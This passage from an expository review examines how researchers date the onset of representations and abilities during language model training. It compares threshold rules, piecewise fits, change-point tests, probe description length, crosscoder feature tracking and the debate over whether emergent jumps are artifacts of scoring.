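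The conclusion also depends on the unit of time. Larger batches bring the onset forward when time is measured in updates, but delay it when time is measured in tokens, because each update uses more tokens. A claim that some change in training "speeds up" a representation therefore needs to specify the unit.

### An earlier case: grammar in BERT

Two years earlier, in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) had used the shape of the curve to date onsets in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. The researchers scored this structure by how often the best head for each kind of relation picked out the right word. They separately tested grammatical ability by counting how often the model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than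 the incorrect one paired with it.

For both scores, they looked for the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The formula subtracts the gain over the previous Δ steps from the gain over the next Δ steps. It therefore selects the point where the slope increases most sharply, although Aoyama and colleagues describe the rule as choosing the sharpest slope. On an S-shaped curve, the sharpest increase in slope comes before the sharpest slope.

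The break in the attention score, which Chen and colleagues named the structure onset, came before the break in grammatical accuracy, the capabilities onset. Both occurred during a steep fall in the model's prediction error between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and the pattern held for all three training seeds. The changes were still abrupt when the team replaced accuracy with continuous scores, and when they measured training progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by steps.

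They also trained a model with a penalty that discouraged attention heads from linking grammatically related words throughout training, and neither onset clearly appeared. After 100,000 steps, its grammatical accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.74 for the normal model. This is better evidence of a real transition than a bend in the curve alone, because it suggests that the later ability depends on the earlier structure. It supports the order of the two onsets more than the exact steps at which they occur. They examined five public BERT runs as well, but the checkpoints were too far apart to show when the spike occurred.

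### A date for every curve

The main objection is that these methods return a date even for a smooth curve, because each one picks the best candidate and there always is one.

The rule that Chen and colleagues used can fail badly on the example curve. Suppose checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and training ends at step 20,000. With Δ = 1,000, the rule returns step 1,000, the earliest date the formula allows. With Δ = 5,000, it returns step 15,000, the latest. Over 5,000-step spans, the gains shrink wherever the formula can be applied, so the rule selects the step where they shrink least. Requiring the maximum to be positive would prevent the second result but not the first.

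A piecewise-linear fit has a different problem. The table below compares two fits of three joined lines to the example curve, using checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 12,000. The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the lines and the curve.

| Knots | Typical error in accuracy | Gain per 1,000 steps in each segment |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 8,000 | 0.0077 | 0.059, 0.029, 0.010 |
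| 1,000 and 6,000 | 0.0078 | 0.035, 0.059, 0.014 |

The fits are almost equally good, but their first knots are 4,000 steps apart. The rise speeds up at the knot at step 1,000 and slows down at the one at step 5,000. A little noise could change which knot a researcher reports as the onset.

The induction-head and BERT curves are less vulnerable because they start flat and then rise sharply. Many probe curves lack this shape. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, accuracy had already jumped by the second checkpoint, so a first line would have no flat stretch to fit.

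Statisticians have documented the same problem with level shifts. *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection* (2014) tests a method for finding jumps on simulated data that rise or fall steadily in places. When the slopes were pronounced, the method detected false jumps, often near the middle of a slope. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), a study of the long temperature record for central England, warns that a model allowing only level shifts will fit a trend with a series of them.

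### Testing whether there is a break

Defenders of the approach reply that a researcher should establish that a break exists before dating it. The basic method compares the best fit with a break to the best fit without one.

An ordinary significance test would be too lenient here. The search tries many knots and keeps the one that fits best, so the fit with a break will look better even if the data are a straight line plus noise. Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, corrects for this by generating thousands of artificial datasets with no kink, running the same search on each, and counting how often the improvement in fit is at least as large as in the real data.

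Hansen applied the test to a well-known claim that economic growth slows once government debt passes some level. In 218 years of data for the United States, the best-fitting kink was at a debt of 43.8% of GDP. But in 15% of the datasets simulated without a kink, adding one improved the fit at least as much, so the test did not reject a straight line. Hansen called the result inconclusive because the test had only a modest chance of detecting a kink of the estimated size.

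The same paper shows how to give a range for the knot. The method fixes the knot at each candidate value and measures how much worse the fit becomes. The confidence set consists of every candidate whose fit is not significantly worse than the best. For the debt data, the 90% set ran from 30.8% to 70.0%, and 70% was the highest value the search allowed, so the data put no real upper limit on the knot. In Hansen's simulations, the more familiar 90% intervals, calculated as the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, contained the true knot only 67% to 75% of the time, compared with 87% to 91% for confidence sets with simulated cutoffs. Muggeo (2022), in *Package ‘segmented’*, the manual for another program that fits joined lines, also warns that intervals based on the normal distribution are reliable only when the kink is clear-cut.

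A researcher can also report finding no break. The procedure in *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization* (2020) first tests for a change, and if it detects none, the interval for the date of the change covers essentially the whole series.

Checkpoint studies have few observations for such tests. D'Angelo (2025) simulated series with a single jump halfway through in *Testing for a General Changepoint in Medical and Psychometric Studies*. With 30 observations, a test designed for this purpose detected a jump as large as the noise's standard deviation 56% of the time, and a jump half that size 18% of the time. With 50 observations, the rates were 81% and 28%.

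For most probe curves, however, low power is less of a problem than mistaking a smooth bend for a corner. Accuracy typically rises by many times the noise, so the test easily detects a change in slope, even on a smooth curve. On the example curve up to step 12,000, adding one knot at step 6,000 to a straight line cuts the squared error to about a twentieth, although the curve has no corner. Rejecting the straight line shows only that the curve is not straight. It is more useful to compare the broken line with a smooth alternative such as a sigmoid. If the sigmoid fits as well, the data give no reason to believe in a corner.

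Penalties for extra knots make such comparisons fairer, since a model with more adjustable numbers can always follow the data more closely. One common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + p · ln(n)

Here n is the number of checkpoints, RSS is the sum of squared errors and p is the number of adjustable values. The preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC. Each new knot adds two values, its position and a change in slope, so with 30 checkpoints it must cut the RSS by about 20% to lower the BIC. Muggeo's program can use the BIC to choose the number of knots.

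Penalties work best when the candidate models include one that resembles the truth. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) simulated series with a steady trend and a seasonal cycle but no jumps. Three penalized methods whose models included both the trend and the cycle rarely added a jump. Different penalties can select different models for the same data. For the central England temperatures, the BIC selected a model with only level shifts, while a penalty based on how briefly a model can describe the data selected one with shifting trends. On a smooth curve with little noise, more frequent checkpoints will tend to justify more knots, because many short lines follow a curve better than a few long ones. If the number of knots keeps growing as the checkpoints get closer together, the bend is probably gradual.

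Researchers can also report the slope on each side of the knot, with its uncertainty. Given only the date, a reader could mistake step 5,000 in the example curve for the start of learning, when the gain per 1,000 steps fell there from 0.059 to 0.029. For induction heads, a near-zero slope followed by a steep one would support the claim that something began.

The choice between a jump and a corner also affects how precisely the onset can be dated. Fong and colleagues summarize how quickly the error in the estimated location shrinks as observations are added. If the true curve has a jump, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations, so eight times as many checkpoints cut it to about an eighth. *Estimation, inference and model selection for jump regression models* (2026) derives a confidence interval that narrows at this rate. If the curve has no jump, the error of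 the same estimator shrinks only with the cube root of the number of observations, so eight times as many checkpoints halve it. When joined lines are fitted instead, the error shrinks with the square root, whether or not the true curve has a corner. For joined lines, the *chngpt* package offers intervals designed to remain valid when there is no corner. In that case, the interval is for the location of the best-fitting knot, which need not correspond to any event in training.

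## The view that continuous descriptions should replace a single date

Different rules place the onset of the example curve at steps 2,309, 3,578, 4,000 and 7,732, and each date follows correctly from its rule. Skeptics conclude that researchers should not look for a date at all, because accuracy rises a little at every step and no step is qualitatively different from the steps around it.

A date also discards information. Suppose another network jumped from 50% to 95% accuracy in a single step, at step 3,578. With a threshold of 0.7, it would have the same onset as the example curve, which had completed only 44% of its rise by then. The date doesn't show how fast the representation formed, how accurate it became, or how well it withstands disturbance. Skeptics would rather measure these properties directly.

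### Describing the whole curve

One option is to report the onset for every threshold. The result is a function, T(θ), which gives the first step at which accuracy reaches θ. For the example curve, some of its values are:

| Threshold θ | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T(θ) | 1,414 | 2,828 | 4,472 | 7,483 |

If a curve never falls, T(θ) is the checkpoint curve with its axes swapped, so it loses no information. A reader can look up when accuracy reaches 75% (step 4,472) or 85% (step 7,483). If the curve falls at any point, T(θ) records only the first time it crosses each threshold.

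A shorter description is the rise interval, which runs from the step at which the curve has completed 20% of its total gain to the step at which it has completed 80%. For the example curve, these are steps 2,000 and 8,000, where accuracy is 0.59 and 0.86. Unlike a single date, the interval's width distinguishes a jump from a slow climb. The ratio of the interval's end to its start helps compare the shapes of curves. The invented curve B, which has a lower ceiling, has a narrower rise interval, from step 1,250 to step 5,000. Both intervals end at four times their starting step, so the two curves have the same shape and differ only in speed and height.

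The 20% and 80% cutoffs are a convention. With 10% and 90%, the interval for the example curve would run from step 1,333 to step 12,000. Fractions closer to the ceiling are hard to measure because the curve is flat there. It doesn't complete 95% of its gain until step 17,436. Like the dates from the fraction rule, the interval depends on when training stops. If training stopped at step 12,000, the interval would shrink to steps 1,874 to 6,414.

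The area under the curve combines speed and height in one number. If training ends at step E, the area between the example curve and its baseline is

0.45 · (E − 4000 · arctan(E/4000)),

with the angle in radians. Dividing by E and adding the baseline of 0.5 gives the average accuracy over training, which is 0.763 for E = 12,000. This average uses every checkpoint, so noise at any one of them matters little. But it cannot distinguish a gradual rise from a sudden one. A jump from 0.5 to 0.95 at step 4,996 would give the same average.

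The area can also reverse an order.

| End of training | Average accuracy, A | Average accuracy, B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 6,000 | 0.655 | 0.678 | B |
| Step 12,000 | 0.763 | 0.750 | A |

B is ahead if training stops before about step 9,700, and A is ahead if it stops later. Using the area avoids choosing a threshold, but the length of the run then affects the result in a similar way.

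### How much effort a probe needs

All these summaries start from probe accuracy, which can be high either because the network represents a property clearly or because the probe had enough training data to extract it from a tangled representation. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that distinguishes these cases.

They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations, but only Alice has the labels, such as the part of speech of each word. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, each label would take −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigned to it. For a property with two values, a label would take 1 bit if the probe assigned it a probability of 50%, 0.15 bits at 90%, and 0.014 bits at 99%.

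Bob doesn't have the probe, though, so the total must also cover the cost of conveying it. One method, the variational code, adds the cost of describing the probe's weights. The other, the online code, avoids sending the weights. Alice sends a small first batch of labels without using any probe. She and Bob each train an identical probe on that batch and use it to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The description length is

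L = n₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(batch i + 1),

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i batches gives to the correct labels in the next. If a few examples are enough to learn the property, the later batches are cheap and L is small.

Voita and Titov tested the measure on ELMo, an early language model, by comparing real parts of speech with a control task in which every word had a randomly chosen tag. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags had a longer description length (302 kilobits, compared with 173). The measure also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. On the next layer, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for a version with random weights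 above the word embeddings, but the random version needed about 50% more bits.

This makes the measure attractive for checkpoint curves, where high scores from untrained networks are a recurring problem. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot et al., 2023) tracked nine language tasks over 2 million training steps of BERT, with five training seeds. It expressed each description length as a percentage of the untrained network's. Probe performance on parts of speech reached 90% of its final level within the first 10,000 steps, but the description length kept falling. On question answering and two other tasks, the probes' scores improved little while the description lengths continued to shrink.

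Interpreting the parts of the total separately is riskier. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) applied the method to models trained on different amounts of text. Most of the reduction in total length came with fewer than 100 million words. However, the part that describes the probe was generally smallest for untrained models. A simple probe has a short description even if it predicts badly, so a researcher who looked only at that part could conclude that training had made the property harder to read.

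### One ability with several dates

Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-2 1B shows how much a list of dates can leave out. Besides the pairs that differ in a morally loaded word, the study used three other sets of paired sentences at the same 37 checkpoints. The sentiment pairs differ in one adjective, such as "excellent" or "terrible". In each syntax pair, one sentence contains a grammatical error. The compositional pairs keep the same verb but change the moral meaning with milder words, such as giving bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. For each set, the baseline was a classifier that only counted words.

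| Sentence pairs | Word-only baseline | Onset (0.70 rule) | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.960 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.976 |
| Compositional | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.769 |
| Syntax | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.774 |

The order of the dates matches the order of the baselines. For moral words and sentiment, the word-counting baseline is above the 0.70 threshold, so a probe can cross the threshold while doing worse than a word counter. The moral-word probe did this at step 1,000, when it scored 0.76 against a baseline of 0.86. It had passed 0.86 by step 4,000. The compositional probe passed its baseline of 0.63 between about step 2,000 and step 5,000. Measured against these baselines, the two representations may have appeared at about the same time.

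The dates also leave out a large difference in final accuracy. Two of the curves level off above 0.95 and two near 0.77. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether 0.77 is the limit of the model or of a linear probe that receives only the activations averaged over a sentence.

The paper describes the rises for moral words and sentiment as step-like, each completed within one 1,000-step gap between checkpoints. Measured by the rise interval, the rise for moral words was fast but took more than one gap. Average accuracy went from 0.586 at step 0 to 0.953 at step 36,000, so 80% of the gain corresponds to an accuracy of 0.88, and the score at step 1,000 was well below that.

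Since word cues could explain the order of the dates, Reblitz-Richardson added a stricter test for the compositional pairs. The pairs come in four types, depending on whether a motive, recipient, consequence or role decides the moral meaning. He trained a probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the deciding words with the others. A probe that had only learned individual words should fail this test, and the word counter scored about 0.60.

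| Step | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.667 |
| 5,000 | 0.78 |
| 9,000 | about 0.82 |
| 36,000 | 0.83 |

In the fully trained model, the probe scored 0.848, which is good evidence that the model represents something beyond the words. Transfer accuracy was better than word counting by step 2,000 and had passed 0.70 by step 3,000. The ordinary compositional probe reached 0.70 at step 5,000 (averaged over four data splits), and the transfer curve levelled off around step 9,000. A researcher could defend any of these steps as the date the model acquired this ability, and the curve shows how they are related.

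The harder test probably passed 0.70 first because the ordinary score is averaged over all 16 layers, including layers where the property is hard to read, which lower the average.

### How much noise a representation withstands

Accuracy on the moral-word pairs was about 0.94 at step 4,000 and barely changed over the next 32,000 steps. To look for changes that accuracy no longer showed, Reblitz-Richardson measured what the paper calls fragility. This involves training a probe on ordinary activations, then adding random noise to the test activations at seven levels, from 0.1 to 100. The critical noise is the lowest level that pushes accuracy below 0.6, and a representation is fragile if its critical noise is low.

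A simplified case shows why the critical noise can reveal more than accuracy. Suppose every test example lies at a distance m on the correct side of the probe's boundary, so accuracy is 100%. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, accuracy falls to 60% when σ is about 3.9 times m. Doubling m doubles the critical noise but leaves accuracy without noise at 100%.

The same calculation shows that activation size is a confound. If all the activations doubled in size, m and the critical noise would double too, so the representation would appear twice as robust without carrying the information any more clearly. In OLMo-2 1B, activation size grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. Reblitz-Richardson therefore repeated the measurement with each layer's activations rescaled to a standard size at every checkpoint.

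| Moral-word pairs | Step 4,000 | Step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.942 | 0.953 |
| Critical noise, uncorrected | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| Critical noise, corrected for activation size | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The representation seemed to become four times as fragile after accuracy leveled off, but the correction removed most of that change. Similarly, for the compositional pairs, the uncorrected figure fell from 6.6 to 1.8, while the corrected one rose from 4.1 to 5.9. Without the correction, late layers also seemed to tolerate up to 14.7 times as much noise as early ones, but the corrected ratio stayed near 2.

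In another experiment, measured fragility differed between models with nearly the same probe accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson took the checkpoint from step 1,000 and trained copies of it further on three kinds of text: fables and fairy tales, blunt statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writing by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 0.74 or 0.75 in all three. After correction for activation size, the critical noise was 1.37 for the model trained on blunt statements, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. (These values come from a formula instead of the list of noise levels, so they are not comparable with the table.) This suggests that probes can read two representations equally well even when one is less robust to noise, but the evidence is thin, since the 95% interval for the difference between the blunt-statement and fable models ran from 0.01 to 0.91.

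### Following features across checkpoints

Probes can track only the properties that a researcher has thought to label. Crosscoders remove this restriction by letting an algorithm find the properties. They extend an older tool, the sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in the activations that is active on certain inputs, such as plural nouns. Separate dictionaries for separate checkpoints would be hard to compare, because a feature in one might have no clear counterpart in the next. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints together:

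activations at checkpoint t ≈ bₜ + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ,ₜ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activity of feature i on input x, and it is the same for every checkpoint. The vector dᵢ,ₜ is the feature's direction at checkpoint t, and bₜ is a constant. The training procedure penalizes features that contribute on many inputs, so the length of dᵢ,ₜ shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature does not help reproduce the activations. That length measures the feature's strength, and plotting it against t gives a curve for each feature over training.

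Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 features. Some features were present in the random initial weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, but they reached full strength at very different times, and some rose abruptly while others rose slowly. A single onset date would not fit all of these features, nor would a single description of learning as sudden or gradual.

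Simpler features tended to appear first. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while those that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. However, in a sample of 100 features, the correlation between a feature's time of peak strength and its complexity, as scored by a language model, was only 0.31.

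Around step 1,000, most features also changed direction by close to 90 degrees, so a probe fitted before that point would probably fail after it.

Ge and colleagues tested whether a feature's strength measures how readable it is by training linear probes to predict when each feature was active. Stronger features were easier to predict, with an average correlation of −0.867 between strength and probe error. The crosscoder supplied the probes' labels, so the result supports that interpretation of strength but cannot show that the crosscoder found the right features.

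The surge near step 1,000 seems to recur across training runs. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) found it again in versions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M trained from different random initial weights. In Pythia-160M, about 84% of the feature births the study counted occurred in the first of its three training phases.

A feature's strength does not show whether the model uses it, so Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, estimated how much removing each feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form. They fitted crosscoders to two or three checkpoints at a time and divided each feature's effect at one checkpoint by the sum of its effects across those checkpoints. For Pythia-1B, they compared checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature that detected the word fragment "ans" had 53% of its effect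 at the first checkpoint and 15% at the last, while one that detected prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last.

Features for particular fragments thus became less important, and features for grammatical categories became more important. Much of this happened after the model's accuracy on verb forms had levelled off, at about 4 billion tokens. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, features tied to one language similarly merged into features shared by several. Ordinary accuracy curves would not show these changes.

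### Why cut-offs come back

Defenders of dates can accept all these findings and still argue that researchers often need to know which of two things came first. A full description of A and B shows that accuracy was higher for B until step 5,280 and higher for A afterwards. To say which property the network learned first, researchers must still decide what accuracy counts as having learned it.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) observe in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that description length, when measured with the online code, is the area under a curve of the probe's error against the amount of data used to train it. Like the area under a checkpoint curve, it can rank two representations differently depending on where the curve stops. On a part-of-speech task, ELMo's lowest layer had the shortest description length with 461 examples, but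 with about 475,000 examples the next layer's was the shortest, 43% shorter than the lowest layer's.

Their remedy is to choose a tolerance ε, the error at which the task counts as solved. One of their two measures counts only the error in excess of ε. The other is the smallest amount of data with which the probe gets down to ε:

min{n : error(n) ≤ ε}

This method has the same form as the fixed-threshold rule for onsets, with probe examples in place of training steps. Whitney and colleagues regard choosing the tolerance explicitly as an advantage. If there are too few examples to reach the tolerance, the method gives only a lower bound, whereas description length would still produce a ranking.

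The other continuous measures also use cut-offs. Fragility depends on the accuracy below which a probe counts as having failed. If accuracy is already below 0.6 without noise, as it was for the compositional pairs during roughly the first 2,000 steps, the critical noise is automatically at its lowest possible value. Part of the early rise in robustness therefore reflects only the rise in accuracy.

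In crosscoders, the cut-off is harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present at a checkpoint if its strength exceeded 0.3, and by this definition most of the features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. But the height of a feature's strength curve is arbitrary, as He and colleagues point out in work that fitted a crosscoder to readout weights instead of activations. Doubling a feature's activity and halving the length of its directions leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so only the shape of the curve is meaningful. A cut-off of 0.3 has a consistent meaning only if researchers first rescale every curve, for instance to a peak of 1. The cut-off then works like a threshold set at a fraction of the best score.

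He and colleagues still tried to identify when the readout changed most. They combined six measures of change, including how far features rotated and how much their strength changed, and looked for the period when these changes coincided more than they would if each measure were randomly shifted in time. For the Pythia models, this period fell between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. An interval implies less precision than a single step, but it can still be compared with events that fall clearly outside it.

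A crosscoder's results also depend on which checkpoints researchers include. Bayazit and colleagues selected theirs by looking for large changes in accuracy and in the activations, and they acknowledge that the selection can influence the conclusions. The crosscoder would miss a feature that formed and vanished between two selected checkpoints. Including more checkpoints reduces this risk, but memory and computation grow in proportion to their number. Fitting a linear probe takes far less computation, so a researcher with a specific property in mind can often test many more checkpoints with probes than with a crosscoder.

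## Whether the measure creates the onset

The same checkpoints can produce very different curves depending on which score researchers plot. If a score stays near zero until a network is almost perfect, its curve will show a sudden onset even if the network improves steadily. Averaging a score over many separate properties can have the opposite effect, making progress look steady even if each property appears suddenly.

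### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

The debate about scores began with comparisons of models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) reported that accuracy on some tasks, including some kinds of arithmetic, stayed low as language models grew and then climbed steeply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. An exact-match test gives credit only if every token of an answer is right, so it can hide a long, steady improvement in accuracy on individual tokens.

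This effect can be large. If a probe reads each of the 64 squares on an Othello board with accuracy p, and its errors on different squares are independent, it reads the whole board correctly with probability p⁶⁴.

| Accuracy per square | Whole board correct |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 0.996 | 0.77 |

Raising accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the errors, but the whole-board score barely rises. Raising it further to 0.99 lifts the score from 4% to 53%. The last row uses the accuracy that Nanda and colleagues reached on the finished Othello-GPT. Even their probe would misread nearly one board in four.

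Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one missed flip can make several squares wrong. If all the errors fell on the same few boards, a probe with 95% accuracy per square could decode 95% of boards perfectly. The calculation therefore shows how far the two scores can diverge, and the gap may be smaller for real probes.

All-or-nothing scoring also changes the estimated onset on the example curve. Suppose a probe's accuracy on each of several squares follows A(t), its errors are independent across squares, and the onset is the step at which it reads all of them correctly half the time.

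| Squares that must all be right | Accuracy needed on each | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 3,694 |
| 4 | 0.841 | 7,071 |
| 8 | 0.917 | 14,220 |
| 16 | 0.958 | never |

The network learns each square at the same rate in every row. As with log-odds, researchers can convert a threshold from one measure to the other, since getting all eight squares right half the time is equivalent to 0.917 accuracy on each.

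Rules based on shape cannot be converted this way. By step 2,000, accuracy per square has completed a fifth of its rise, while the eight-square score has completed less than 2%. The eight-square curve has a long flat start that the per-square curve lacks, and a piecewise-linear fit could easily place a knot where that flat start ends.

### Jumps that survive a continuous score

If scoring explained every jump, the jumps should disappear under scores that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most did, but later studies found some that remained.

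Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) came close to onset dating in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by testing checkpoints from within training runs. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested a checkpoint on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, instead of against time. On this scale, the curves for the three model sizes nearly coincided.

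On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start. The other four were exam questions and math word problems, in English and Chinese. On these, all three models stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

To check whether accuracy had created this bend, Du and colleagues rescored the two exam sets with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option bent at about the same loss. Another measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. This score improved before the bend, but that does not show that the models knew any answers, because a model can improve its score just by spreading its probability more evenly. Putting all the probability on one random option scores 1.5 on average, while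 giving each of four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 · 0.25² = 0.75. The models did no better than 0.75 until the loss reached about 2.2.

Counting right and wrong answers therefore does not cause the bend. The actual cause is harder to identify, because a model that fails a multiple-choice exam may lack the relevant information or may be unable to answer in the required format. The value of 2.2 also applies only to this training data and tokenizer.

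Jumps can also depend on the training seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, varying only the seed. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded. Successes first appeared abruptly, when the networks became deep or wide enough, but after that their share rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model per size would see a jump at the first size whose model fell into the successful group.

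Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. For each sum, they took the log-loss on the model's worst-predicted token, then averaged these losses over all the sums. The models still formed two groups. This score is continuous but demanding, because one badly predicted digit is enough to give a sum a poor score.

The same team ran a test with ordinary log-loss on a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made 80 copies, each with different random weights in its final layers, and trained them on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. Some copies scored near 0% on the exam, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. Their log-losses also fell into separate groups, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The low-scoring group had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, which suggests the bend Du and colleagues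 found on exams may also partly reflect learning the format.

These experiments show that a jump between two models can remain under a continuous score and still result from chance. Because they compare finished models, they do not show how quickly any one network went from failure to success.

### Jumps hidden in an average

Averaging can have the opposite effect, making sudden changes look gradual. Suppose a probe reads each of 1,000 properties with 50% accuracy until that property's accuracy jumps to 95%, and the jumps happen at different steps. If the share of properties that have jumped by step t is t² / (t² + 4000²), a fifth have jumped by step 2,000, half by step 4,000 and four fifths by step 8,000. Their average accuracy is exactly the example curve, so nobody could tell from that curve whether the network learned each property suddenly at a different step or learned them all gradually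 together.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that smooth loss curves often hide sudden changes. They first split the loss into a separate curve for each training example. Because one example may depend on several skills, they then split each curve by the direction in which training moved the weights.

Their method, POLCA, picks a limited set of directions in which the loss curves most sharply. For an example x and a direction b, it estimates how much movement along b between two checkpoints changed the loss:

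(slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

Another term corrects for curvature. Summing these amounts over training gives one curve for each example and direction. A clustering algorithm groups the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

In a test on a small model that added three-digit numbers, clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, such as units and tens. Clustering the POLCA curves also separated out the digits that required a carry. Carrying is a distinct arithmetic skill, so this is good evidence that the method groups examples that the model learned in a similar way.

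The evidence that each group was learned suddenly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where the slope increases most, the same rule Chen and colleagues applied to BERT. They call the breakthrough hidden if the average date for a group falls after the overall loss has flattened. But the slope rule also gives a date for smooth curves, so a group that improved slowly late in training could count as a hidden breakthrough.

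Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report another change that the loss curve did not show. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, and found abrupt shifts in statistics of the words it produced, including how many were real words. The result comes from one small model, and part of the jump may come from counting whole words, since a word is usually correct only if all its letters are. If letter errors are independent, raising the accuracy per letter from 70% to 90% raises the share of correct five-letter words from 17% to 59%.

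Researchers who use probes can check for both effects with little extra work. For Othello, they can plot the score for each of the 64 squares alongside the average and the whole-board score. If the scores for all the squares rise slowly, a jump in the whole-board score comes from the scoring method. If each square's score jumps at a different step, averaging is what makes the average curve smooth.

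### From model size to training time

The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scores is the same whether they are plotted against model size or training steps. Other parts of the emergence debate apply less well to training steps.

Each point on a plot of model sizes is a separately trained network, often several times larger than the one before. Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting weights of two sizes have no meaningful relation, even when researchers use the same seed number for both. A jump between neighboring points can therefore come from the seed. In contrast, neighboring checkpoints belong to the same network, whose weights change only a little with each update. A jump between them might come from the test items or from fitting a new probe, but not from a new training seed.

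Probes also differ from the tests in the original debate because they usually predict one label at a time, so a single mistake doesn't make a long answer count as wrong. Accuracy per square is therefore closer to partial credit than exact match is, but it still applies a cut-off to each prediction.

### Accuracy and log-loss

A probe assigns a probability to every possible label. Accuracy measures only whether the correct label got the highest probability, while log-loss is −log₂ p, where p is the correct label's probability, and is measured in bits, as description length is.

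Suppose a square holds one of the current player's discs. At an early checkpoint, the probe gives "empty" a probability of 50% and each player's disc 25%. At a later checkpoint, it gives "empty" 48%, the current player's disc 46% and the opponent's 6%. Both predictions are wrong, so accuracy on this square hasn't improved, but the log-loss has fallen from 2 bits to 1.1. A small further change would make the prediction right. If the predictions for many squares are this close, they can all become right at nearly the same step, and accuracy will jump even though the probabilities changed gradually.

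Log-loss does not always give an earlier date, though. Suppose that, for every item, the probe behind the example curve gives its preferred label a probability equal to its accuracy, such as 70% when it is right 70% of the time. As accuracy rises from 0.5 towards 0.95, the log-loss falls from 1 bit towards 0.286. At step 4,000, accuracy has completed half of its rise, but the log-loss has completed only 21% of its fall. The log-loss reaches its halfway point at about step 6,900, because a given gain in accuracy lowers it more when accuracy is already high.

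Billa found a large difference in the other direction when dating models' outputs by two measures. The first date was the step at which a model got at least half of its answers entirely right, and the second was the step at which the average log-probability of the correct characters passed the midpoint between its first and last values. Each condition had to hold for three checkpoints in a row. The log-probability date came 3 to 15 times earlier, when the models typically got only 0–15% of answers right.

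Much of this early gain may have come from learning what answers look like. The models chose among 41 possible characters, so an uninformed guess gives a loss of about 5.4 bits. Learning only that the next character is a digit reduces the loss to 3.3 bits, without any arithmetic. Billa therefore used accuracy to decide when a model had learned a task, which makes sense in a study of what models can do.

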